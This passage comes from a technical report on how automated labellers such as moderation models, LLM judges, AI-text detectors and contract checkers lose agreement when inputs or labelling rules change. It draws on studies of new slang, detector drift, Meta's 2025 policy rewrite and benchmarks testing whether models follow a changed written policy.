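Evidence that labellers fail on new vocabulary is stronger. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give the example of "gammon", which went from meaning ham to being a political insult. A post that uses it as an insult is a new kind of item, even if the calibration set has plenty of posts about ham. The same words can now deserve a different label although nobody has changed the rule. The old labels are still correct because the old posts were about ham.

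To test new words directly, the same researchers replaced a word in each of 341 Reddit sentences with a recently coined synonym from a set collected between 2020 and 2023. The substitution should not change the correct label. GPT-4o labelled the two versions differently in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Some of these changes may have little to do with the word being new, since an ordinary synonym can also change a borderline label.

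In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic use. For example, some people use the word for Android, the phone operating system, to call others low-class. The researchers compiled 974 such terms and tested models on 490 toxic sentences containing them and 134 harmless sentences containing new terms. They also used a general set of 368 sentences without new terms.

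Comparing accuracy on the two sets would be misleading, because 79% of the sentences with new terms are toxic, compared with about 45% of the general sentences. The next table therefore compares the share of toxic sentences that each labeller caught. I calculated approximate shares for the general sentences from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Labeller | Ordinary toxic sentences caught | Toxic sentences with new terms caught |
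|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 43% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to use web search | 90% | 93% |

Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, missed nearly all the sentences with new terms. GPT-4o missed almost half, though a company that had calibrated it on ordinary abuse would have expected it to miss about one in eight. The much newer Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well on new and ordinary abuse, probably because its training data included many of the new terms. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle next year's slang.

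Keeping a model version fixed, as Pinterest does where it can, prevents unplanned changes in the labeller, but it also means the model learns no new terms. Cui and colleagues address this by training a small model to search the web when it meets a term that might be new, and to read the results before deciding. Search can only help once people have explained a term online. In building their list, they counted a term as toxic only if the first page of search results revealed a harmful use, so the test leaves out slang that only a small community understands.

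A language model wrote the test's example sentences, which people then checked, and real posts may be messier. The researchers also chose terms that look innocent, so the results describe a difficult kind of new vocabulary, though some of the terms are years old. The study therefore shows that a labeller can do well on familiar abuse and badly on unfamiliar terms, but it doesn't measure how quickly a particular labeller's performance declines.

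### New languages, users and formats

A labeller may accept text in a new language but label it poorly. Perspective supports Chinese, but it caught fewer than half of the ordinary toxic sentences in the table above. It wrongly flagged only about three of the 204 harmless ones, so a lower threshold might have caught more of the toxic ones. A threshold chosen for posts in one language can be wrong for another, even if the scores still generally rank toxic posts above harmless ones.

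New groups of users can matter as much as new languages. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained 81 models and tested them on prompts from later periods, other user groups and other regions. Performance fell by 73% on average, and losses were especially common when the user group or region changed. A company should not expect a loss of that size, because the study measured how well models followed instructions and many production labellers are general-purpose models not trained on one group's prompts. It still has good reason to check agreement separately for each new market.

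Format also affects how a labeller performs. According to *Opir* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, earlier work found that toxicity classifiers trained on social media performed much worse on conversations between people and chatbots. These conversations contain more role-play and instructions than forum posts. A platform that uses its existing comment labeller to moderate a new chatbot would create the same shift in inputs.

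Input length has been studied less. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) notes that researchers have tested language models on harmful content almost entirely with single sentences. A labeller calibrated on single comments may have to find one threat in a thread of 200, or recognise harassment that consists of many mild remarks. A company cannot predict how often the labeller will succeed at these tasks from its agreement rate on single comments.

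### Human writing that detectors take for AI

AI-text detectors, which label a text as human-written or machine-written, provide unusually clear evidence of input shift. Developers usually train them on human text from before 2022, because later text may come from a language model. The detectors' examples of human writing therefore become more outdated each year.

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, measured the effect by imagining that language models had become common just after 2010. They trained a detector on abstracts of scientific papers posted to arXiv in 2010 and AI rewrites of them, then tested it on abstracts from later years up to 2020. The correct labels are known because almost nobody used a language model to write abstracts in those years. The definition of human writing also stayed the same, and the scientists had no detector to evade.

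The detector mislabelled 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as AI-written, and 26.6% of those from 2020. Ren and colleagues also tested a widely used method for estimating the share of AI text in a whole collection. On purely human abstracts, it reported 2.3% AI-written sentences in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020. These estimates imply that AI writing rose more than sixfold, although almost none existed in that decade.

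Human and AI writing had not become harder to tell apart. A second type of detector, which was trained on AI rewrites and unlabelled text from the year being tested, recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% from 2020. The fixed detector did worse because its examples were out of date. The change may come partly from the mix of subjects, since computer science grew quickly on arXiv in that decade, and partly from how scientists write.

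The same problem may affect current estimates. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on text from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The fixed detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the adapting detector did. Nobody knows the true figure for those years. Pangram, a commercial detector trained on millions of texts in dozens of subjects, gave an estimate close to the adapting detector's, which suggests that more varied training data can reduce the error for now.

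### New models and the shelf life of judges

Machine-written text changes whenever a developer releases a new model. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that the detector Pangram classified only 34% of the new model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram's results improved greatly after an update in May. The company behind Pangram had reported detecting 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text when the model was released. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their unusual prompts and subject matter might explain the difference. If so, a detector can perform well on one kind of text from a new model and badly on another.

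Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a labeller that judges the quality of AI answers becomes outdated as those answers improve, in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, accepted at ICLR 2026. They used mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions with known answers, and divided the models that answered them into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. In mathematics, the weaker models solved 17–26% of the problems and the stronger ones 42–50%.

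Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to choose the correct one. A judge scored a point only if it chose correctly with the answers shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained three small language models as judges, using three training methods. They trained one version of each on the older models' answers and another on the newer models' answers, then tested them all on questions that were not used in training.

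Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.8 on the multiple-choice questions. Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges are not future-proof. Averages calculated from their published mathematics scores help to separate the effect of outdated training from that of harder material.

| Judges | Score on older answers | Score on newer answers |
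|---|---|---|
| No special training | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on older answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on newer answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Judges with no special training lost 3.5 points when they moved from older to newer answers, and judges trained on the older answers lost 3.6. Outdated training cannot explain the first group's drop, because that group had never trained on the older answers. The newer answers were harder to judge, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing.

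Judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, scoring 4.1 points lower than judges trained on newer answers when both assessed the same set. The judges trained on newer answers scored 1.1 points lower on the older answers, so they were not just better judges in general. Retraining helped, but the gain depended on the method and model, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points in mathematics.

New questions often lowered judges' performance more than new answers did. Judges did better on new answers to questions they had seen in training than on answers to new questions, in one case by 10.2 points. If a company takes its calibration items from the same pool as its training examples, it will therefore overestimate agreement from the start.

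These were small models judging answers that are definitely right or wrong, so the figures don't apply directly to moderation. A production labeller that works from a prompt is most like the untrained judges. It has not learned from a particular generation of AI text, but it can still do worse when AI text becomes harder to assess.

### Contracts

Contract language usually changes more slowly than slang, but outside events can force it to change. For decades, many loan agreements set their interest rates using LIBOR, a benchmark for what banks paid to borrow from each other. Its main US dollar rates ended in June 2023, and American lenders largely moved to SOFR, a rate based on overnight loans secured by government bonds. Agreements needed new ways to calculate interest and new terms for what happens if a benchmark disappears. After COVID-19, many drafters also added pandemics and government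 health orders to force majeure clauses, which excuse a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing.

A force majeure clause that mentions pandemics is new wording for an old type of clause, while a detailed procedure for replacing a benchmark is closer to a new type. Contracts from 2015 used to calibrate a clause finder would contain few examples of either.

Older systems had trouble with unfamiliar clause types because of how they were designed. *ConReader* (2022) describes a clause extractor that compares each contract with stored examples of known clause types. When a query concerned a type outside the list, the system had no way to select the relevant examples, so it searched all of them for something similar. *Cross-Domain Contract Element Extraction with a Bi-directional Feedback Clause-Element Relation Network* (2021) describes moving an extractor from individuals'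 contracts to commercial ones as challenging, because the context and the elements to find both differ.

A language model can look for a new type of clause as soon as someone describes it, but someone must first notice that the clause exists. PolicyGuard, the NDA checker, produces one decision for each playbook guideline. If NDAs began to ban entering confidential information into AI systems and no guideline mentioned this, the checker would not label the ban. Agreement on the existing guidelines could stay high even though lawyers were never told about the ban. Checking only the labels would not reveal the gap, so someone also has to read some complete contracts.

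Rare clause types give some idea of what might happen with new ones. Liu and colleagues tested 19 models on commercial contracts and found significantly lower correctness on less common and longer clauses. Models also sometimes reported that a contract had no relevant clause when it did, at a rate of 7% for GPT-4.1 and 31% for a compressed version of the open model Qwen3 8B. The paper describes these rates as shares of all test cases, but only 30% of cases contain a clause, so they are probably shares of the cases that contain one. The study tested all the models at one point in time and does not show that any of them got worse.

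AI tools can miss a well-known type of clause because of its wording. In a 2025 evaluation by the testing company Vals AI, three of four legal AI tools missed a most-favoured-customer clause, which promises a customer terms at least as good as anyone else's. The fourth tool and a human lawyer found it. In *‘Missed-MFN-Gate’ and AI Contract Review*, Waisberg quotes the clause, in which a supplier promises access to its staff "no less favorable than what it provides any other customer". The clause does not mention price or use the usual name for such clauses. Waisberg, who runs a competing vendor, still considers it pretty standard.

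Waisberg then gave the contract to GPT-4o, which missed the clause several times. Later the same day, the same prompts produced a reply that quoted the clause but still concluded that the contract had no explicit most-favoured-customer clause. The case shows sensitivity to wording, and probably some variation between runs, but not drift over time, because it concerns one question about one contract and nobody compared older contracts with newer ones. It still gives a reason to retest a clause finder when drafters adopt new language, since the tool may miss wording that a lawyer may immediately recognise as equivalent.

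### How input shift appears in agreement figures

An input shift doesn't change a labeller's agreement on the frozen calibration set, apart from variation between runs, because the items, their reference labels and the labeller are all the same. If the live material has become harder, agreement falls only on fresh items, so a company that keeps retesting on the old set won't detect the drop.

The fall is usually concentrated in groups that the company can identify, such as posts in one language, posts with new terms or text from a recently released model. It can be easy to miss in an overall figure. If new terms appeared in 2% of toxic posts, GPT-4o's 31-point gap in the Chinese test would lower the overall share of toxic posts caught by only about 0.6 points. By contrast, when known kinds of item arrive in new proportions, agreement within each group stays roughly the same and only the overall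 figure changes.

Agreement between human reviewers may fall in the same groups if the new material is ambiguous. One reviewer may know that "Android" can be an insult while another takes it literally, and both may be unsure whether a particular post uses it as an insult. Cui and colleagues had to settle contested terms in group discussions. If reviewers still agree as often as before, the labeller is probably missing something the reviewers know. If they agree less often, a better model can't restore the old level of agreement until someone decides how the rule applies to the new material.

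## Task-definition shift: the rule behind the labels changes

In task-definition shift, an item's correct label changes because people have changed the rule or how they interpret it. When a moderation team decides that calling someone an "Android" breaks its rule on insults, the correct label also changes for every older post in which reviewers had allowed the same use.

The rule behind the labels can change when an organisation publishes a new one or trains reviewers to interpret the existing text differently. Reviewers can also revise their own standards as they see more cases. A published rule has a date, but changes in interpretation often go unrecorded, and then the organisation cannot tell which version of the rule its reference labels follow.

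### Contract rules with exact limits

Contract review offers the simplest cases because some of its rules are numerical limits. Suppose a software supplier's playbook accepts liability to a customer of up to 12 months' fees, and the company raises the limit to 24 months to close deals faster. Clauses with a cap above 12 months' fees and up to 24 used to need negotiation and are now acceptable, while clauses outside that range keep their labels. If 30 of 200 calibration contracts have a cap in that range, 30 reference labels now wrongly mark a clause as needing negotiation. A checker that still uses the old limit will keep sending such clauses to lawyers who have no reason to change them.

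The company can correct those 30 labels with a spreadsheet formula if the calibration set records the cap itself. If it records only "not acceptable", someone has to open the contracts again. Storing the facts behind a label as well as the verdict is therefore worthwhile, at least where the rule depends on something definite, such as an amount or a number of days.

A contract clause that was once complete can become deficient when a new law takes effect. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage technology risk. Article 30 lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain, including a duty to help the firm when an incident affects the service, either at no extra cost or at a cost fixed in advance. A clause that promises help at whatever hourly rate the supplier charges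 at the time could have passed a bank's review in 2023, but it doesn't meet Article 30 now.

The same clause is still fine in a contract with a retailer, because DORA does not cover retailers. Article 30 also sets further requirements, including rights of inspection and audit, when the service supports a critical or important function. The correct label now depends on who the customer is and what the service is for, so a labeller cannot determine it from the clause alone. The company has to add that information to the labeller's input as well as relabel the calibration set.

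### Meta's 2025 rules on hateful conduct

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its rules on hate speech for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Schneider (2025) lists the changes in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of online services. Meta renamed the section "hateful conduct" and deleted a statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion. It also added permissions, including one for "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Users may therefore call gay people mentally ill, as Fortune (2025) reported, but Meta still bans Holocaust denial and blackface.

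The new permission reverses the correct label for a specific group of posts. Deleting the statement doesn't change any correct labels by itself, but it could affect how a reviewer, or a model with the policy in its prompt, decides a borderline case.

Meta's enforcement figures changed a great deal after the rewrite. In the first report to follow it, Meta had acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. It would be easy to attribute the drop to the looser rule. But Meta had also stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. Leaving wrongful removals aside, the number of removals is

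removals = posts × share that violate the rule × share of violations that Meta finds and removes

The rewrite lowered the second factor and the change in enforcement lowered the third, so we can't tell from the smaller total how much each contributed. Spam removals also fell sharply, from 730 million at the end of 2024, which a rule about hateful conduct cannot explain.

Figures on mistakes have a similar problem. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta claimed to have cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce them. A platform that removes fewer posts will also remove fewer posts wrongly, even if its judgement is no better. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, avoids this problem. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of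 the first half of 2026. But these are global averages, not specific to hateful conduct, and "correct" means correct under the rules in force at the time.

Prevalence also depends on the rule. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that racist and gendered abuse jumped after the policy changes. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". Both claims can be true, because Meta's measure leaves out whatever the new rule allows. Suppose hateful posts got 0.020% of views under the old rule, and a quarter of those views were of posts that are now allowed. Published prevalence would fall to 0.015% without any change in what people post. Views of hateful posts could then grow by a third before the figure returned to 0.020%.

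Isolating the effect of rewriting the rule would require labelling the same posts under both versions, and none of these figures comes from such a comparison.

### New readings of the same text

Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which affected how people label the samples, rather than to a change in the posts. Meta gave the same reason in an earlier report, quoted by The Post Millennial, for most of the increases in nudity and graphic violence on Facebook and Instagram and in bullying on Facebook.

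If Meta's explanation is right, its reviewers' standard changed enough in one quarter to raise measured prevalence by about half. At the midpoints of the two ranges, a labeller that matched the earlier reviewers perfectly would now miss about 35% of what the retrained reviewers call violations, assuming the retrained reviewers still count everything the earlier ones did. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. Meta could support it by having the retrained reviewers relabel the previous quarter's sample. Comparisons with later periods will be even harder, because Meta said its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence.

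In June 2026, engineers at Meta described how the company classifies data fields for its privacy controls. A field called "age" might hold a person's age or the lifetime of a temporary file. The interpretation of a policy can also change as products gain new capabilities. When a reference label changes, the system keeps the old one with its version and origin, so the engineers can still tell which interpretation an old accuracy figure was based on.

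In contract review, the standard may depend on which lawyer supplies the labels. Roegiest and McNulty (2019), in *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, asked nine lawyers to look for five topics in 50 contracts, as they would for a client about to buy a company. The lawyers mostly agreed on where the relevant passages were, but less on where each one began and ended. Models trained on individual lawyers' labels agreed with one another about as much as the lawyers did. A company that replaces the lawyer who labels its calibration set may therefore get a different standard even if its playbook stays the same.

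### Criteria drift

Reviewers can also change their standards without being told to. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet. Within 40 minutes, the practitioners chose criteria, graded outputs as good or bad, and looked at how well the checks matched their grades.

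Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first failed any output unless every extracted item was a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns and one common noun would get a different grade depending on when they graded it.

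One of these two practitioners admitted giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades. This makes labels look stable even after the labeller's opinion has changed.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people adapt them to whatever outputs they see. The evidence for this is thin, since no session lasted long enough to test it. Participants also invented criteria as they went, whereas content moderators usually apply a policy that someone else wrote and reviewers have used for months. The findings therefore apply more to the period when a team is building its first calibration set than to later years.

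In a later test, experts and ordinary users wrote criteria for AI-generated nutrition advice and maths tutoring before and after seeing answers. According to *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), nutrition experts began with no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but wrote 4.2 on average after reading some answers. Their criteria about follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The paper considers whether this is drift or overfitting to the outputs, and its examples suggest both. One expert prohibited paleo diets after an answer recommended one, which filled a real gap in the criteria. The same expert asked for a bulleted list after seeing answers formatted that way. Criteria like the second describe one model's style and may not suit the next model well. The study counted criteria but did not measure how many labels would change as a result.

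In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people, including psychologists, teachers and teenagers, to mark 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again. The total number of labels for the repeated dialogues hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so a manager who watched only the total would have missed the changes in individual labels. On average, people kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique. The label "liking" became 25% rarer, and "labeling" became 46% more common.

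The researchers interpret the changes as growing competence. As evidence, they report that a language model matched human labels slightly better when shown 30 of the later examples than when shown 30 of the earlier ones (0.536 against 0.521, on an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1). But the same people produced the labels for this test in the two weeks between the rounds, after a session where they got answers to their questions about the first round. The later examples may have worked better because they and the test labels reflected the same labelling habits. Although people changed their labels, agreement between them barely improved. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters, rose from 0.319 to 0.327.

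Some of these reversals are noise, because people asked twice about the same item often give different answers. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate an unchanged research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), which is compatible with no drift. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to stand out from that person's usual inconsistency. Despite its title, the paper is better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that standards move in a particular direction.

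Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings. The ideas it then selected scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but after subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, the difference became −0.16. They conclude that the improvement was transient. However, the interval around −0.16 runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original 0.29, so the study doesn't establish whether the gain was real. Basing the correction on one repeated idea per person also adds a lot of noise.

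Hidden repeats can separate noise from drift if there are enough of them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an overused figure of speech in research papers, two annotators marked which sentences they found annoying. Both unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67, and few labels changed to or from "annoying". Yet one annotator called 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a later batch, labelled on a different day. At rates like these, 80 repeats contain only about four to eight annoying sentences, so a change of that size could easily go undetected.

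The largest changes in this literature come from teams that were still writing their guidelines. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports that, while the team refined its guidelines for labelling arguments with an unstated premise, alpha among three annotators rose from 0.018, practically chance, to 0.454 in the third set of texts. Annotators for *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of labelled medical text, at first did not mark "brain" as an anatomical location. The final guideline says that they should, and the team went back and applied it throughout. If a company skips this step, the early and late labels in its calibration set will follow different rules, so no labeller can agree fully with both.

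### Relabelling the same items

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Spotify researchers, notes that relabelling existing data after a guideline changes is often impractical. Older labellers learned the rule from thousands of labelled examples, so the need to relabel also delayed updates to the labeller. With a language model, a company can paste the new policy into the prompt the same day, though the model may not apply it well. Editing the prompt doesn't update the reference labels in the calibration set, so the labeller can now easily be working from a newer policy than those labels reflect.

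Pinterest has experts relabel the golden set under the new policy and keeps both sets of labels. Tian and colleagues call the difference between the two sets the "policy delta" and draw it as a flow diagram, with bands from the old labels to the new ones. For a yes-or-no rule, the same information fits in a small table. This one shows a hypothetical rule change on 10,000 calibration items, 20% of which were violations under the old rule.

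| | Violating under new rule | Allowed under new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violating under old rule | 1,500 | 500 |
| Allowed under old rule | 100 | 7,900 |

Before anyone changes a labeller, policy staff can review the 600 items whose labels changed. If some of the 100 newly banned posts were banned unintentionally, the rule's wording needs more work. Pinterest then scores every labeller, human or model, against the new labels only.

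Tian and colleagues argue that this is enough to catch a labeller that has become worse at the unchanged parts of the policy, because its overall score will be lower. But a gain on the 600 moved items can offset a loss on the 9,400 others, in which case the overall score won't show the loss. Calculating agreement separately for the two groups would show it and requires no extra labels.

Some of the flow also comes from experts labelling inconsistently. If they accidentally reversed their earlier labels on 1% of items, that would be 100 items, as many as the table shows moving from allowed to violating. Asking them to relabel a few hundred items under the old policy as well would show how much of the flow is unrelated to the rule change.

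Label changes on a golden set also do not represent changes on live traffic. In the table, a quarter of violating items became allowed and 1.25% of allowed items became violating, so the new rule looks looser. If the same fractions applied to 10,000 live posts of which 2% were violations, 50 posts would become allowed and about 122 would become violating, making the rule stricter overall. The real number of posts that become violating is probably much smaller, because golden sets contain unusually many edge cases, whose labels are the most likely to change. Only a random sample of live posts, labelled under both versions, can show whether the new rule will lead to more removals or fewer.

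### A labeller that keeps the old rule

Suppose the labeller in the running example keeps applying the old rule after the change in the table, and its usual sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 under that rule also hold for the posts whose labels changed. It then flags 450 of the 500 newly allowed posts and 5 of the 100 newly banned ones.

| | Scored on old labels | Scored on new labels |
|---|---|---|
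| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 1,355 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 845 |
| Missed | 200 | 245 |
| Correctly passed | 7,600 | 7,555 |
| Raw agreement | 0.940 | 0.891 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.62 |

False positives more than double, from 4.0% of items to 8.5%, while misses rise only from 2.0% to 2.5%, because the change mostly loosened the rule. Under a stricter rule, misses would rise instead. Violations also become rarer, falling from 20% of items to 16%, but this explains little of the drop in kappa. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at 0.90 and 0.95, kappa would have been 0.80 with violations at 16%.

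For any yes-or-no rule, the new disagreement rate follows from three quantities. Let D be the old disagreement rate, m the share of items whose label moved, and b the share of items that moved and that the labeller had previously got wrong. Then

D′ = D + m − 2b

When a reference label reverses, a right answer becomes wrong and a wrong answer becomes right, which is why b counts twice. Here D and m are both 0.06 and b is 0.0055, so D′ is 0.109. The labeller was wrong about only 9% of the moved items. Real rule changes tend to affect borderline posts, on which labellers make more mistakes. If the labeller had been wrong about 30% of the moved items, agreement would have fallen only to 0.916.

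As with input shift, a frozen calibration set does not reveal this, because the labeller's agreement with the set's stored labels stays at 0.94. A labeller corrected to follow the new rule, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before, would agree with the new labels on 94.2% of items and with the old ones on 88.9%. A company that requires every update to pass a test on the frozen set would therefore reject the corrected labeller and keep the outdated one.

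New human labels reveal the problem only if the reviewers who supply them have switched to the new rule, and reviewers rarely all switch on the same day. Suppose each reviewer is right 95% of the time under whichever rule they use, and their errors are independent. Two reviewers using the same rule agree on 90.5% of items. If one uses the old rule and the other the new one, they agree on 85.6%, because they nearly always disagree on items whose correct label has changed. When half the reviewers have switched, half of all randomly chosen pairs are mixed, and average agreement is 88.1%. It returns to 90.5% once everyone has switched.

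This dip can hide the labeller's failure from a company that uses human agreement as its benchmark. Before the change, the labeller agrees with a reviewer on 89.6% of items, 0.9 points below the agreement between two reviewers. Halfway through the switch, the labeller's average agreement with reviewers has fallen to 87.4%, but agreement between reviewers has fallen too, so the gap is only 0.7 points and the labeller seems to be doing as well as before. Once every reviewer uses the new rule, the labeller's agreement with them is 85.2% and the gap is 5.3 points.

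## Whether an AI labeller follows a changed rule

When a company changes a rule, the effect on its labels depends on how the labeller learned the old one. A traditional classifier learns a rule from labelled posts and stores it in its weights. It never receives the policy text, so it keeps applying the old rule until someone retrains it on new labels.

A language model used as a labeller reads the rule in its prompt. Palla and colleagues, who named this approach policy-as-prompt, argue that a company can adapt such a labeller by editing the prompt, without retraining. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for this purpose. Developers give it a written policy, and the model reasons over the policy and returns a label with an explanation (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*).

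Editing the prompt is enough only if the text of the rule determines the labels. But a language model has also been trained on many examples of hate speech and nudity, and on opinions about what platforms should ban. If a company's rule matches those common standards, the model can score well even if the rule has little effect on its labels. A better test changes the rule while keeping the item the same.

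### The same image under opposite rules

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built such a test, PolicyShiftBench, from 265 images and 28 policies. The policies cover seven areas, including nudity, violence and privacy. Each prompt contains one policy per area, and the model should block the image if it violates any of them. One nudity policy, for general social media, allows nudes in classical art, while another, for family services, blocks them. The correct answer is "block" for half of the 2,000 combinations of image and prompt, and all but three of the images should be blocked under some prompts and allowed under others.

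Three AI models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed an identity card. A program then applied each policy to the majority answers to produce the correct answer. The correct answer for an image therefore changes only when the policy changes.

The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs that show the same image under different policies, so that the correct answer changes. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the policies gives the same answer twice and scores 0, even though half its answers are right. Random guessing would score about 25.

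| Labeller | Accuracy (%) | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | not reported |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below random guessing because it usually gave the same answer under both policies. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the general-purpose models, got only about half the pairs right. Reasoning before answering raised the score of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased its time per image from 0.12 to 13 seconds.

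People who saw the image and the policies, but not the benchmark's answer, matched that answer 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other. Reviewers who could see the benchmark's answers judged 95% of them reasonable. Some of the apparent human errors may therefore be errors in the benchmark, but people also find it hard to apply seven policies at once.

The benchmark's policies come from different kinds of service and usually differ in several clauses. A real revision may change only one sentence in a long document, and a model could overlook that change more easily. So although the scores show that many models respond weakly to the written policy, they don't predict how often a model will fail to apply a particular edit.

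### Training a model to read the policy

To try to fix the problem, the researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs of prompts with the same image, where one policy blocks the image and the other allows it. The training penalises the model unless it rates "block" as clearly more likely under the blocking policy than under the allowing one. Without that penalty, the larger version's average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9.

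This version reached 86.3% accuracy on policies it had seen in training, close to the human 88%, but 69.9% on new policies, where people reached 90%. The model had learned to respond to policies, but much of its success depended on having seen them in training.

One of the new policies, for a service that verifies identities, allows only images of identity documents or bank cards. All four privacy policies in PolicyShiftGuard's training blocked identity documents. The larger version of PolicyShiftGuard was right only 15.3% of the time on the reversed policy.

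A small model that blocked almost nothing scored 1.3% on this part of the test, so the policy forbids nearly all the images there. PolicyShiftGuard therefore let through about 85% of the forbidden images. Its published accuracy and F1 imply that it blocked about 80% of forbidden images in the other six areas, so it did not have a general tendency to let them through. It most likely kept applying the kind of privacy rule it had learned.

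Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as badly on the reversed policy, at 17.3%, but the cause may be different. Judging by its scores, it caught only about 17% of forbidden images under all the policies in that half of the benchmark, so a general reluctance to block would also explain the result. Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.0%, so a model can follow the reversed policy from the prompt alone.

PolicyShiftGuard's Policy Shift Score of 70.4 on the new policies barely reflects this failure. That half of the benchmark has only one privacy policy, so privacy images produce hardly any pairs with opposite answers. A company that tests a labeller with such a score should check that the test includes pairs with opposite answers for every clause it cares about.

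Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to text in *CoPE*. CoPE is a small language model (9 billion parameters) from the company Zentropi. For each of seven kinds of harm, the team wrote a moderate policy and four versions that were stricter or more permissive. In some areas they also made smaller changes, such as removing one protected group from a hate-speech policy. The same text could then violate one version and be allowed under another, so a model that only recognised typical hate speech could not learn all the labels.

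This training works only if each policy is clear. The team asked a language model to reword each policy without changing its meaning, then used a labelling tool based on GPT-4 to label the same texts under both wordings. People reviewed the texts whose labels differed and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. A company could use the same check before it adopts a new rule. If two wordings with the same intended meaning produce different labels, reviewers may also read the rule differently.

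Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on texts and policy versions that they had left out of training. Its F1 was 0.91 on hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, and 0.90 on toxic speech, compared with 0.75. Both models scored 0.88 on self-harm. On harassment, CoPE scored only 0.73, but GPT-4o scored 0.30 because it caught just 17% of violations.

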